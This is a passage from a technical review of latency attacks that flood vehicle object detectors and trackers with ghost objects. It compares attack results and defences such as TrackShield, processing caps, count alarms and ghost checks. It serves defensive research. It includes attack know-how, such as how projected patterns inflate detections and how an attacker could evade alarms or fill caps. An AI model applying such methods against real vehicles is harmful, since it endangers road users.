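TrackShield lowers the tracker's score by 1.06 points on clean video. Under attack, it keeps the vehicle's software running on time and removes nearly all the false objects, but the tracker then misses 12,047 of the 12,075 real ones, more than it missed without the defence. MOTA rises from −1,544.08 to −0.07, which is still below the 0 that a tracker would score by reporting nothing.

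Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence protects speed, not accuracy. They argue that a timely but poor result still lets other parts of the vehicle detect the problem and respond, whereas a stalled tracker leaves them acting on old information. The argument is reasonable if the vehicle has such a fallback and its software treats an empty list during an alarm as a failure. A vehicle that treated the empty list as an empty road would be in more danger than one that received 190,000 ghosts.

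They also tried a gentler pruning rule that spares tracks in their first frame. Under attack, the average pool rose from 2.3 to 50.9 tracks and the number of false objects rose to 6,021, while the tracker still missed over 95 percent of the real ones. The attack had spoiled the detections before they reached the tracker, so no rule for deleting tracks could fully restore them. But this attack had no perturbation budget, and a weaker attack might leave more real objects for the tracker to find.

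The guard also does not limit work done before matching. Some trackers run a small network on every detection to recognise the same person again later. When Gu and colleagues added parts of TrackShield to such a tracker, tracking time under attack fell from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame, of which the recognition network took about 10.85 seconds. A cap on the number of detections passed from the detector to the tracker, as in TrackFlood, would limit that work too, so the two defences complement each other.

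The published TrackShield results do not include an adaptive attack; the test patterns were computed against the undefended system. An attacker who knows the defence cannot push the number of compared pairs above 564, but could try to overload steps that the guard does not cover or keep the counts just low enough to avoid an alarm. The attacker could also trigger pruning with a moderate number of ghosts, so that the tracker ignores any real object that comes into view, such as a pedestrian.

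### Crowded scenes

Even without an attacker, a busy junction can contain more objects than a cap allows. Both TrackFlood's cap and the hard guard rank detections by confidence, so they tend to discard distant and partly hidden objects first. The guard ranks tracks by how long they have been matching, so someone who has just appeared ranks near the bottom.

TrackShield did little harm on clean video, but that result probably understates this problem. Gu and colleagues set each cap so that 99 percent of clean frames stayed within it, but they took those frames from the same video used for the test. A vehicle may go from a quiet road to a crowded square within a minute, and caps based on the quiet road would then discard many real people. Even on the test video, at least one cap removed something in 11.2 percent of clean frames.

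The monitor is also sensitive to its settings. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6 to 4 made TrackShield treat nearly every clean frame as abnormal. It kept deleting new tracks, and MOTA on clean video fell from 56.51 to 17.43.

In the busiest of the seven test videos, the attack raised the number of tracks only from the normal 41.5 to 50.2, which made the whole system 6 percent slower. TrackShield reduced the pool to 4 tracks, which probably did more harm than the delay it prevented.

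A developer could avoid much of this loss by basing each cap on what the hardware can process in time instead of on what a normal scene contains. An ordinary street image gives NMS about a hundred candidates, while many devices can handle thousands, so a cap of 2,000 would leave room for a scene twenty times as busy.

The TrackFlood results suggest that the tracker also has spare capacity. At 16/255, YOLOv10 output 65 objects per frame, more than ten times the normal number, and ByteTrack still met every deadline. A cap of 65 objects per frame would have discarded almost nothing on clean images. But with that cap, a tracker that keeps objects for 30 frames could accumulate 1,950 tracks, so it would need a separate limit on the number of tracks. A slower system has less spare capacity. In the TrackShield tests, the slowest 1 percent of clean frames already took more than 41 ms, leaving less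 than 9 ms before the 50 ms deadline.

Exempting pedestrians and cyclists from the caps would protect the people most at risk, but an attacker could then flood the system with ghost pedestrians. *TrackFlood* mentions this problem but does not solve it. A separate, higher cap for pedestrians would at least limit the total work and stop ghost cars from displacing detections of real people.

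## Do floods of ghost objects slow down deployed systems?

Researchers disagree about whether floods of ghost objects cause harmful delays in deployed systems. Some have measured delays of several seconds, while others repeated the published attacks under more realistic conditions and found little harmful delay. Caps can discard real objects, and adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images, so if delay is the only worry, these defences are justified only if the harmful delays occur in practice.

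### The case against the attacks

In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and colleagues call latency attacks on NMS in their current form "just fantasy". Their evidence comes from EVADE, a framework for testing whether an attack that works on paper also works in practice. According to Gu and colleagues, the study covers the four attacks on NMS with public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and the variant by Schoof and colleagues. Monteuuis and colleagues generated 114 sets of attacked images and used seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three export formats, three datasets and three defences.

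None of the attacks transferred between YOLO versions, or between model sizes within a version, so an attacker has to know exactly which model the target uses. The universal patterns also failed when the dataset changed, even from one collection of driving images to another. Converting the detector to another file format did not stop the attacks. Overload also still worked after INT8 quantisation, which speeds up the network by storing its numbers in 8 bits.

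Phantom Sponges and Overload had already reported that their patterns rarely work on other models, and a later group found that Phantom Sponges patterns computed from dark images worked only on dark surfaces. The dispute is therefore more about what an attacker can find out than about whether patterns transfer. An attacker can download the well-known models that most public projects use, but a car maker's own detector is harder to obtain. An attacker who has chosen a road can photograph it in advance, which helps with the change of dataset but not with an unknown model.

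Monteuuis and colleagues measured how the running time of NMS grew with the number of synthetic boxes they fed it, rather than timing every attack on every platform. They then compared the results with the delays that different applications can tolerate, which range from 100 to 500 ms. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, no detector could propose enough boxes to exceed these limits.

This method has an advantage over timing individual attacks, because if NMS is fast enough at the largest number of boxes the detector can propose, no image can make it too slow. But the result covers only NMS on the hardware tested.

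### Three defences and the boxes they leave

EVADE also tested purification, JPEG compression and a lower cap on the number of results. For purification, Monteuuis and colleagues used PDM-Pure, a diffusion model designed to remove adversarial perturbations in general. They counted the boxes left after NMS on YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, and on some other models.

| Defence | Boxes left under attack |
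|---|---|
| None | 152–300 |
| PDM-Pure, YOLOv8n | 5 under all four attacks |
| PDM-Pure, YOLOv8x and YOLOv12n | 4–5 |
| JPEG compression, YOLOv8n | near normal under three attacks, 55 under Overload |
| JPEG compression, YOLOv12n | less consistent, 64 under Daedalus |
| Limit on results (max_det) lowered from 300 to 10 | 6–8 |

With PDM-Pure, YOLOv8n also reported 5 boxes on images without an attack, so the purifier seems to have removed the floods completely. It may still be too slow for a vehicle. The diffusion-based patch defence that Zheng and colleagues timed took about 12 seconds per image, far longer than most of the delays it would prevent. JPEG compression is much faster, and many cameras already apply it, so Monteuuis and colleagues included it as something that might weaken an attack even when nobody had planned a defence.

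Neither test involved an attacker who optimised the pattern to survive the cleaning. In the GateDrain experiments, such an attacker defeated all twelve cleaning settings, although the target was an image classifier.

The last row of the table follows almost entirely from the cap. If the software keeps at most ten results, the count cannot exceed ten, whether NMS received 50 boxes or 8,000. The figures without a defence are also capped, at the default limit of 300, so a count of 300 could mean that 300 boxes survived NMS or that several thousand did.

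The last row stays below ten, which is odd because an attack that fills all 300 places in every image should also fill all ten. The two sets of figures may be averages over different images or settings. Even without an attack, the cap reduced the normal count from 6 boxes to 5. Monteuuis and colleagues chose a cap of 10 to match the number of objects in individual COCO images, but a busy street can easily contain more.

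As Gu and colleagues point out, none of these counts measures how long NMS took. Lowering max_det, which caps the number of boxes the detector outputs, does not reduce the work of NMS. Purification and compression act before the detector runs, so they probably reduce the number of boxes entering NMS, but the published counts don't measure that reduction.

Monteuuis and colleagues have good reason to count boxes instead of milliseconds, since counts are easier to reproduce on different hardware. But the speed of NMS depends on how many candidates enter it, and Chen and colleagues designed Overload to maximise that number. The final count could therefore be modest even when NMS requires a lot of computation.

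EVADE has a stronger case when it criticises the original tests for setting max_det to 30,000. Few applications need that many results, and the setting passes far more ghosts to later steps than a normal system would. However, the setting should make little difference to the published NMS times.

### Delays of several seconds

The longest reported delays come from attacks that use projectors. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (Muller, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents DetStorm, which computes a separate pattern in advance for each kind of surface, such as roads, buildings and cars. During the attack, a camera records the scene, and software divides the picture into these surfaces and joins the matching patterns into one image for the projector, leaving out areas such as the sky, where a projector has no effect. The patterns change as the scene changes.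 In the main tests, the attacker knows the detector but not which NMS method or tracker the target uses.

Muller and colleagues tested DetStorm in simulated and real scenes, with seven detectors, four trackers and five graphics processors. The attack increased the number of detected objects by 506 percent on average and delayed the results by up to 8.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 112 metres in that time. In simulated drives with Autoware, an open-source driving system, delays of 0.27 seconds or more led to collisions.

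These headline figures do not describe a single typical case. An increase of 506 percent would turn 6 objects into about 36. In the TrackFlood tests, YOLOv10 and ByteTrack met every 33 ms deadline with 65 objects per frame, so an increase of that size would not explain a delay of 8.1 seconds on similar hardware and software. The longest delay probably came from a much larger flood, a slower processor or a slower tracker. Muller and colleagues describe 8.1 seconds as about 260 times the previous maximum, which was the 0.03 seconds that Daedalus achieved with printed patterns, but in simulated experiments DetStorm's delays were 170 percent higher than those of Phantom Sponges.

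*SlowPerception*, which also uses a projector, reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and collisions in 97 percent of simulated drives. SlowTrack, a digital attack, caused crashes in about 95 percent of simulated drives with the Baidu Apollo driving system, compared with about 30 percent for earlier attacks. These rates depend on how the simulated vehicle responds to late data. A vehicle that stopped safely whenever its data became too old would have fewer collisions, but the attacker could then make it stop at will. None of the attacks Gu and colleagues compared had been tested in a full on-road deployment.

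EVADE did not test DetStorm. Gu and colleagues say this is because its code is not public, although the DetStorm paper gives an address for the code. Monteuuis and colleagues expect DetStorm to share the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but this is an inference. One of those weaknesses is a dependence on dark or bright surfaces, which DetStorm's separate patterns were meant to overcome. Monteuuis is also a co-author of the DetStorm paper.

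The two sides also measured different parts of the system. EVADE's argument about delay covers processing only up to NMS, while SlowPerception and SlowTrack also add work for the tracker, where ghosts can accumulate over many frames. SlowTrack slowed the tracking step by an average factor of 453.8 and the whole camera system by 28.4, which fast NMS would not prevent. EVADE's transfer results still matter because an attacker has to fool the detector before ghosts can reach the tracker.

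### What counts as too late

Gu and colleagues offer a simple model of when a slowdown in one step makes the whole system late. Let T be the normal total time, f the share of it taken by the attacked step, and A the factor by which the attack slows that step. If the steps run one after another, the total time becomes

T × (1 + f × (A − 1))

and the system misses a deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

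In the Groundswell measurements on an RTX 3090, YOLOv5s normally takes 15.2 ms, of which NMS takes 1.7 ms, so f is about 0.11. The strongest flood slows NMS 18-fold. The next table shows the slowdown needed to miss different deadlines. Its last column assumes that the time per pair of boxes stays at the 0.17 nanoseconds measured under the strongest flood.

| Deadline | Slowdown of NMS needed | Candidates needed |
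|---|---|---|
| 33 ms | 12-fold | about 15,000 |
| 100 ms | 51-fold | about 32,000 |
| 500 ms | 286-fold | about 76,000 |

YOLOv5 proposes only 25,200 boxes at the usual image size. Even if all of them reached NMS, the total time on this card would be about 67 ms, so a flood can break a 33 ms deadline but not a 100 ms one. The same detector and hardware can therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on the deadline.

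The bit-flip attack gives a similar result. According to Gu and colleagues, *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) reports an increase of up to 71.6 ms after 31 changes to the detector's parameters in memory. This increase is more than twice the 33 ms limit but less than 100 ms.

The detector must finish within 33 ms to keep up with a camera that records 30 frames a second. The limits of 100 to 500 ms restrict how old the information can be when the vehicle acts on it. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 36 cm in the 26 ms that Groundswell adds, a distance that would rarely matter by itself.

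The small delay can grow if the system queues late frames. At 41.4 ms per frame, the detector falls another 8 ms behind with each frame, so after ten seconds it would be working on images almost two seconds old. A system that skips to the newest frame avoids this build-up, but would process about 24 frames a second instead of 30. Most published timings do not show which policy the system used, although the policy can determine whether the same small slowdown is a minor nuisance or a serious danger.

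The upper end of EVADE's range seems too high for a moving vehicle. Muller and colleagues cite 100 ms as the acceptable delay for a self-driving car's whole system, and collisions in their simulations began at 270 ms. NMS can use only part of the time allowed for the whole system, because the detector, tracker and planning software also need time. Half a second may be harmless, though, for a surveillance camera that counts visitors.

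### The detector, the image size and the processor

YOLOv5 can propose about 25,000 boxes and YOLOv8 only about 8,000, so YOLOv5 can cause almost ten times as much work in NMS. This difference matters when NMS runs on a computer's main processor instead of its graphics processor. In that case, Monteuuis and colleagues found that attacks could delay NMS by 2 seconds on YOLOv5 but by less than 500 ms on YOLOv8.

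Even the sceptics' results are therefore consistent with a dangerous delay for an older detector that runs NMS on the main processor. For YOLOv8, a time "below 500 ms" might still be too long. If an NMS routine takes 2 seconds for 25,000 boxes and its time grows with the square of the number of boxes, 8,000 boxes take about 0.2 seconds, twice the limit that Muller and colleagues cite for a self-driving car.

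The maximum number of boxes also depends on image size. Doubling the height and width of a 640 by 640 pixel image quadruples the number of grid cells, so YOLOv8 would propose 33,600 boxes instead of 8,400. The Ultralytics software passes at most 30,000 of these to NMS, which still requires nearly 13 times as many comparisons as before. A developer who chose larger images to detect distant pedestrians could not rely on the 8,000-box limit to keep NMS fast.

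A system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would probably reject most Phantom Sponges ghosts, whose scores barely pass the usual 0.25, unless the attacker knew the setting and recomputed the pattern. But a higher threshold also discards real objects that the detector is less certain about, such as people partly hidden behind a car.

Measurements on small computers contradict EVADE's conclusion about graphics processors if that conclusion is applied broadly. Under the Overload attack, YOLOv5s took 217.8 ms on a Jetson NX in the attack's original tests and 418.5 ms on a Jetson Xavier NX in tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues. Both times are well over 100 ms. On an A100, it took 54 ms, which is too slow for 30 frames a second but well within EVADE's limits.

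The small devices may be slower than the ones EVADE used. The distinction between running NMS on a graphics processor and on the main processor is also not clear-cut, because the two processors share the work in the implementation that Wang, Wang and colleagues profiled. A slow main processor, or slow data transfer between them, can delay NMS even if the graphics processor does most of the calculation.

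### Delays caused by memory

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose in *Latency Attack Resilience in Object Detectors* that the root cause of the delay is instead minor page faults, which arise from how the computer manages memory. Erh-Chung Chen led both this work and the work on Overload.

An operating system divides memory into small blocks called pages, often 4 kilobytes each. When a program first uses a page of newly reserved memory, the processor usually has to interrupt the program while the operating system assigns the page. This interruption, called a minor page fault, takes very little time because it doesn't involve reading from a disk, but a flood of ghost objects may cause thousands of them.

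Suppose NMS keeps a table with one bit for every ordered pair of boxes, recording whether they overlap too much. With 100 boxes, the table takes 1,250 bytes and fits in one memory page. With 20,000 boxes, it takes 50 million bytes, or about 12,200 pages. If each page caused one page fault lasting a microsecond, the faults alone would add about 12 ms, and more on a slower processor.

Copying a large table into newly reserved memory can cause page faults, which may account for part of the copying time that Wang, Wang and colleagues measured on desktop graphics cards. Page faults would not explain the delays on the Jetson computers, where the overlap calculations were the bottleneck, so memory is unlikely to be the root cause on every device.

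Chen, Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses between implementations based on the system's current state. Where page faults are the main problem, a developer might also reserve enough memory when the program starts and reuse it for every frame. Both remedies could make the same flood less harmful, though neither would reduce the number of comparisons. A delay measured with one version of the software may therefore not occur with another.

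### A measurement that would settle the dispute

A flood probably can't delay NMS enough to matter on a fast graphics processor with a recent detector and ordinary image sizes, as the sceptics argue. But the timings on Jetson computers show that it can on some devices with older detectors, and systems with a tracker can have much longer delays. It is unknown how many deployed systems are vulnerable, because nobody has measured the published attacks on a representative set of them.

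A useful test would run on the hardware and software that a manufacturer installs, with its normal thresholds and caps. The attacker would compute the pattern for that exact detector and deliver it through the camera, for example with a projector. A separate test of the same pattern on a detector unknown to the attacker would show how much the attack depends on inside knowledge. *TrackFlood* already follows part of this approach. It cites EVADE as one reason for measuring every delay on the target device and reporting weak and strong attacks separately.

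The researchers would record how many candidates enter NMS in each frame, how long NMS takes, how many objects the tracker holds in memory and how old the information is when the vehicle acts on it. Chen and colleagues divide NMS into filtering, sorting, calculating overlaps and deleting boxes. Timing each step and counting page faults would show which explanation of the delay applies to a given device. The camera would have to keep delivering frames at its normal rate, because timing one image at a time cannot reveal a growing queue.

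They would then repeat the test with different limits on how many boxes enter NMS, for example 1,000, 2,000, 8,000 and 30,000. Gu and colleagues found no published measurement of this kind. If the vehicle reacted in time even at the highest limit, floods would not be a practical threat to that system's speed. If it reacted in time only at the lower limits, the results would show how low the limit must be. Running the same limits on crowded scenes without an attack would show how many real objects are discarded at that limit.

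## Do ghost checks hold up when the count is inflated?

Researchers designed and tested most ghost checks for one or a few false objects. Two papers on flooding attacks argue that such checks fail against hundreds of ghosts because they start too late or add to the delay. Checks that compare objects with each other have the added problem that most of those objects may be false. Hardly anyone has run a ghost check on a flooded detector, so much of the argument on both sides is inference.

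### The cost of checking every object

A check that examines each object separately takes longer as the number of objects grows. Shadow-Catcher, for example, takes 3 to 21 ms per object. At an illustrative 5 ms per object, six objects take 30 ms and 300 take 1.5 seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. The Ultralytics software reports up to 300 objects by default, so this delay can occur even when NMS finishes on time.

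No published test has timed a ghost check while an attack inflates the number of detections, but two experiments timed similar per-object steps. In one, the TrackShield test, Gu and colleagues used a tracker that runs a recognition network on every detection. With the defence, they measured 0.11 seconds per frame on clean video and 10.94 seconds under attack.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, attacked a traffic-monitoring system in which a detector passes each car to a larger network meant to read its number plate. Over ten images, the number of calls to that network rose from 6 to 9,315, and the system slowed from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second. A ghost check would probably take less time per object than such a large network, but its workload would grow in the same way.

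Per-object checks can run faster if the system processes several objects together, because batching makes better use of a graphics processor. In the AESOP tests, a higher confidence threshold first cut the calls to 5,576, and batches of 16 then doubled the speed from 0.009 to 0.018 images per second. Batching did not remove any of those calls. A smaller network might gain more from batching, because starting each call would take up a larger share of its running time.

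Sampling would reduce the number of checks. If half of 300 reported objects are ghosts, six randomly chosen objects will all be real less than 2 percent of the time, so a few accurate checks are enough to reveal a flood of ghosts. But they don't show which of the remaining objects are real. Sampling is also a poor defence against a single ghost, since checking six of ten objects at random would miss it 40 percent of the time.

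A third option is to check only objects that could affect the planned path. If ghosts are spread evenly and a tenth of them lie near the path, 300 ghosts require 30 checks, or 150 ms at 5 ms each. An attacker who can project onto the road could concentrate the ghosts near the path. The system would then need a limit on the number of checks per frame and a rule for the objects it has no time to check. Treating them as real lets ghosts make the vehicle brake, but the system may miss a pedestrian if it ignores them.

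### A defence that made the delay longer

The clearest measurement of how an integrity defence performs when a detector is flooded with false boxes comes from cooperative perception, in which vehicles share sensor data by radio to detect objects that one vehicle alone cannot see. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues assume that an attacker controls one of these vehicles. The attacker alters the LiDAR features that the vehicle sends, so that the receiving vehicle's detector proposes many small, scattered boxes at plausible heights. The attacker has to work from the receiver's previous frame, so it first shifts those features to match the vehicles' current positions.

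Of the four models tested, only CoAlign became more than 90 times slower under attack, taking an average of 4.08 seconds per frame on the test vehicle's graphics card. The least affected model, V2VAM, became about 23 times slower, taking 1.01 seconds.

Wang and colleagues then added ROBOSAC, a defence that looks for malicious vehicles by repeatedly running the detector on data from different groups of vehicles and checking for agreement. The table gives the results on an RTX 4090, a faster graphics card. Slowdown is the added time divided by the normal time.

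| Model | mAP50 under attack, no defence | mAP50 with ROBOSAC | Slowdown, no defence | Slowdown with ROBOSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0 | 0.71 | 81.1 | 777.9 |
| CoAlign | 0 | 0.72 | 86.9 | 785.5 |
| V2VAM | 0 | 0.77 | 23.5 | 221.4 |
| Where2comm | 0 | 0.74 | 48.3 | 451.9 |

ROBOSAC restored much of the accuracy but made the slowdown nine to ten times worse. With AttFusion, which normally takes 18 ms per frame, the result would arrive after more than ten seconds. The nearly constant ratio suggests that ROBOSAC ran the slowed detector about nine or ten times per frame. ROBOSAC probably also multiplies the processing time when there is no attack, but *CP-FREEZER* does not report that timing, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the defence's normal operation.

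This result applies to defences that rerun the detector. A check that runs once on the finished list adds its own time but does not repeat the slow step. ROBOSAC might also work better with a time limit on each run, though nobody has tested this. If a group of vehicles produced no result within 100 ms, the system could treat the group as suspicious and try another, or use only its own sensors.

Adversarial training did not help either. After five rounds of training on the attack, most of the models no longer detected anything. V2VAM kept an mAP of 0.89 but was still 18.7 times slower under attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that training for robustness and keeping a detector fast are unrelated aims. Underload's timings on camera detectors contradict this as a general rule. The other models' drop to zero accuracy may also only mean that this particular training failed.

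### Checks that start too late

Muller and colleagues argue that a check cannot prevent the harm caused by delayed detections if it has to wait for those detections. They tested this with PercepGuard's motion check in a simulated drive towards a vehicle blocking a junction. PercepGuard detected DetStorm's flood of ghosts, which were not optimised to move realistically, but it could run only after the 0.27-second delay, when the collision was already unavoidable.

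The argument holds only if the detections are late. On hardware that processes the flood in time, PercepGuard could still raise the alarm before any harm. The argument also doesn't apply to earlier evidence, such as the number of boxes that pass the confidence threshold. That count is available before NMS compares any of the boxes, so checking it could warn of a flood almost at once. A timer could also give a warning if no list has arrived by the deadline. Neither method would identify which boxes are ghosts, but both would give the vehicle a chance to respond before the slow step ends.

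### When most of the evidence is false

Context checks such as SCENE-BERT judge each object by the other objects in the list. Suppose a street contains six real objects and an attacker adds 294 ghost cars. Of the 44,850 possible pairs, about 96 percent are two ghosts and only 15 are two real objects. The check would then judge a real pedestrian mainly by how well it fits with ghost cars. A simple rule that accepts classes often seen together would accept all the ghosts, because cars commonly appear with other cars. This is an inference from how the checks work, since their developers did not test them against so many ghosts.

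Comparing two models on the same image should make a flood of ghosts easier to notice than a single one. If a segmentation model finds ten real objects and the detector reports those ten plus 290 ghosts, the consistency score is 20/310, or 0.06. With a single ghost, it would be 0.95. If the flood affects only the detector, the system could also keep the ten objects that both models found. But Muller and colleagues found that DetStorm and Phantom Sponges also created false segments and wrong labels in YOLACT, a segmentation model. They illustrate the effect but give no error rate, so it is unclear how many ghosts would pass such a comparison.

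They also report that the image features inside DetStorm's ghost boxes resemble those of the class the detector reports, which would mislead a tracker that matches objects by appearance. This is weaker evidence that the ghosts would fool GhostBusters, which its developers trained specifically to tell pictures from real objects.

Motion checks depend on following the same object over several frames, which a flood can also disrupt. In the TrackShield accuracy test, the undefended tracker confused one object with another about once for every 92 real objects it found on clean video, and about once for every five under attack. After such an error, PercepGuard might receive a sequence of boxes that begins with a pedestrian and ends with a ghost, and raise an alarm about the pedestrian. A flood with a limited perturbation budget would probably cause less confusion.

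Laser checks avoid this problem when the attacker floods only the camera, but they still have to examine every object. They are also less useful in cooperative perception because vehicles share data mainly to detect hidden cars, such as those behind buildings, which a vehicle cannot check with its own laser.

### Noticing a flood from the count

A system can detect that the count has been inflated without knowing which objects are false. In the Groundswell tests, YOLOv5s produced 101 candidates on a clean image and 13,000 under even the mildest attack. An ordinary street scene would not cause such a jump from one frame to the next.

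TrackShield's monitor implements a count alarm. It measures normal variation by the median distance from the median, so a group of people walking into view does not distort it much. An attacker might add ghosts slowly so that the monitor eventually treats them as normal. To make this harder, the monitor learns only from frames that neither raise the alarm nor exceed any of the tracker's caps.

Gu and colleagues tested different alarm thresholds on 400 clean and 400 attacked frames. Their results reflect the combined effect of the alarm and TrackShield's response, because deleting tracks changes the next frame's counts.

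| Alarm threshold | Clean frames flagged | Attacked frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| 6 (default) | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 91.2% |

At 30 frames a second, the default threshold would flag about 94 clean frames a minute, and a threshold of 8 would flag about nine. A threshold of 8 therefore seems better if the alarm is to affect how the vehicle drives. The very high rate at a threshold of 4 may come from feedback: deleting new tracks lowers the share of matched detections, which keeps the alarm on. All the frames came from a single video, which was also used to set the monitor's normal values.

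A count alarm can catch attacked images that a classifier based on appearance misses. Li and colleagues trained such a classifier and tested it on ten attacked images. It removed eight, but the other two still caused 1,895 calls to the plate reader and kept the system busy for almost nine minutes. They report that the classifier did almost no good, and explain that no classifier can separate clean from attacked images when every image is attacked. Their figures suggest instead that it failed because missing a fifth of the attacked images is enough to stall such a system. The hundreds of calls per image would easily have triggered a count alarm.

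Smaller floods are harder to notice. If a tracker normally holds 20 tracks, give or take 3, an increase of 18 would score 6 on track count, which does not exceed TrackShield's default threshold. Checking 18 more objects at 5 ms each would add 90 ms, or nearly three frames at 30 frames a second. TrackShield's other signals would probably reveal the increase sooner, but nobody has tested an attack designed to stay below the alarm threshold.

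### After the alarm

After the alarm goes off, the system still has to locate the real objects, but its object list is unreliable. For a short time, it can rely on objects it was tracking before the attack. TrackShield's version of ByteTrack keeps a track for 30 frames after its last match, or one second at 30 frames a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time, slightly more than it needs to stop with hard braking. But the tracker only predicts where those earlier objects should be, so it will miss a pedestrian who steps out after the attack begins.

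The system can also rely on LiDAR or radar, slow down, hand control to a driver or stop. An attacker can try to trigger any of these responses. Gu and colleagues' survey describes Semantic-DoS, an attack that adds short, safety-related phrases to a robot's audio input. The phrases trigger the robot's protective stop in up to 98.3 percent of attempts, even though there is no danger.

An emergency stop would be a particularly bad response to a count alarm, because it would undo the protection that the ghost checks provide. To stop a vehicle with one ghost pedestrian, an attacker has to make the ghost believable enough to pass the checks. If the count alarm also stopped the vehicle, the attacker could trigger it with a flood of crude ghosts that every check would reject.

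A milder response to a flood would give the attacker less. Any vehicle needs a plan for when mud or low sun blinds its camera, and an attacker can already trigger that plan by covering the lens. If the vehicle responds to a flood the same way, for example by slowing down and relying on its other sensors, the attacker gains little extra from the flood. In cooperative perception, the vehicle could ignore the shared data. It would lose sight of distant and hidden objects, but radio jamming can cause the same loss.

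### Recognising ghosts or limiting work

Limits are appealing because they don't depend on recognising an attack. Gu and colleagues write that a cap "has no bypass rate". For comparison, they cite an attack on language models that evaded three kinds of detector more than 98 percent of the time.

Raising the confidence threshold, the simplest way to recognise ghosts, has performed badly. In the DetStorm tests, a threshold of 0.4 lost 33 percent of the real detections and a threshold of 0.5 lost 71 percent. Muller and colleagues add that an attacker could aim for higher confidence. CP-FREEZER still made detection tens of times slower after the threshold was raised from 0.2 to 0.35.

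Only some form of recognition can stop a single ghost or return a mostly correct list of objects during a flood. Some recognisers also hold up against an attacker who knows about them. For example, comparing two models still worked well against a whole-image attack designed to make their outputs agree.

Caps can also drop real objects, and an attacker can increase that loss. Gu and colleagues argue that the operator fixes the loss by choosing the threshold, while a recogniser's errors grow as attackers adapt. This is true of crowded scenes without an attack, where the loss is the number of real objects above the cap. Under attack, ghosts can fill the cap even in a quiet scene. Muller and colleagues describe hundreds of false speed limit signs displacing a traffic light, and point out that a lower cap is easier to fill.

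The survey includes another example of the same problem. When an attacker used many false identities to overload a shared cloud service, a global limit cut the longest delays for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 ms. But the service then rejected 52.1 percent of legitimate requests from unauthenticated users, up from 2.8 percent.

With batching, queues limited to 100 items restored the speed in the AESOP tests to 0.354 images per second by dropping 9,011 of 9,315 requests. Li and colleagues conclude that such a system would fail to record about 96 percent of passing vehicles. But their figure is based on dropped requests, nearly all of which were for ghosts. The system would miss that share of real vehicles only if the queues dropped requests for them at the same rate.

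A cap also has to suit the processing step that follows it. Two attack papers measured total delay under different caps on the number of boxes admitted to NMS. With DetStorm, the delay hardly changed between caps of 5,000 and 20,000 but fell quickly as the cap dropped below 3,000. CP-FREEZER caused its long delays even though the software admitted only 1,000 boxes to NMS, and lower caps still left slowdowns of up to 20-fold.

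If NMS accounts for nearly all the added time with AttFusion, each pair of boxes took about 2.5 microseconds, about 15,000 times as long as in the Groundswell tests. Boxes in a laser scan can point in any direction, so their overlap takes more calculation. At 2.5 microseconds per pair, a cap of 100 candidates would limit NMS to about 12 ms. AttFusion normally has 44 candidates per frame, so such a cap might be practical, but the published graph stops at about 400.

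Ghost checks and processing limits can work together. A system could limit the number of checks per frame, start with the objects nearest the planned path, and use an alarm on the object count to decide when to stop relying on the list of detections. If the system caps the number of objects it keeps, a good check could also help it keep the real ones. Nobody has tested such a combination against a flood of ghost objects.

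### The defences compared

The last column of the table concerns an attacker who optimises against the defended system. DetStorm tested this directly for cleaning. Three simple filters each removed at least half of the ghosts and kept at least 70 percent of the real detections, but the attack evaded all three once Muller and colleagues included the filters in its optimisation.

| Defence | One ghost | Many ghosts | Adaptive attacker |
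|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Inferred: some protection, since it raises mAP under object-creating attacks | Measured: Underload restores speed on cameras; retraining failed against CP-FREEZER | Untested for attacks designed around the defence |
| Context checks | Measured: AUC of 0.85 to 0.99 | Inferred: weak, because most of the context is false | Measured for relabelled objects, which often pass; untested for ghosts |
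| Comparing two models | Inferred: the image's score barely changes | Measured: AUC above 0.85 when many objects are false or missing | Measured: AUC of 0.95 against a whole-image attack; untested for one matching ghost |
| Physical cues in the image (GhostBusters) | Measured: 99.4% of projected ghosts caught | Inferred: cost grows with the count | Untested for floods |
| Motion checks (PercepGuard) | Measured: most ghosts caught in a small road test | Measured: flood noticed, but too late | Measured for mislabelled objects, with very mixed results; untested for ghosts |
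| Laser checks | Measured: most ghosts caught, though results vary between studies | Inferred: sound evidence against camera floods, but cost grows | Measured: Shadow-Catcher withstood an informed attacker in its developers' tests |
| Image cleaning | Measured: NutNet removes nearly all ghosts made by patches | Measured: resizing cuts NMS time by 90% | Measured: DetStorm evades three filters; untested for NutNet against ghosts |
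| Count alarm | Inferred: no effect | Measured: 91 to 95% of attacked frames flagged | Untested |
| Admission caps | Inferred: no effect | Measured: tracking time falls by 91%; CP-FREEZER still causes long delays | Inferred: the limit on work holds, but ghosts can displace real objects |
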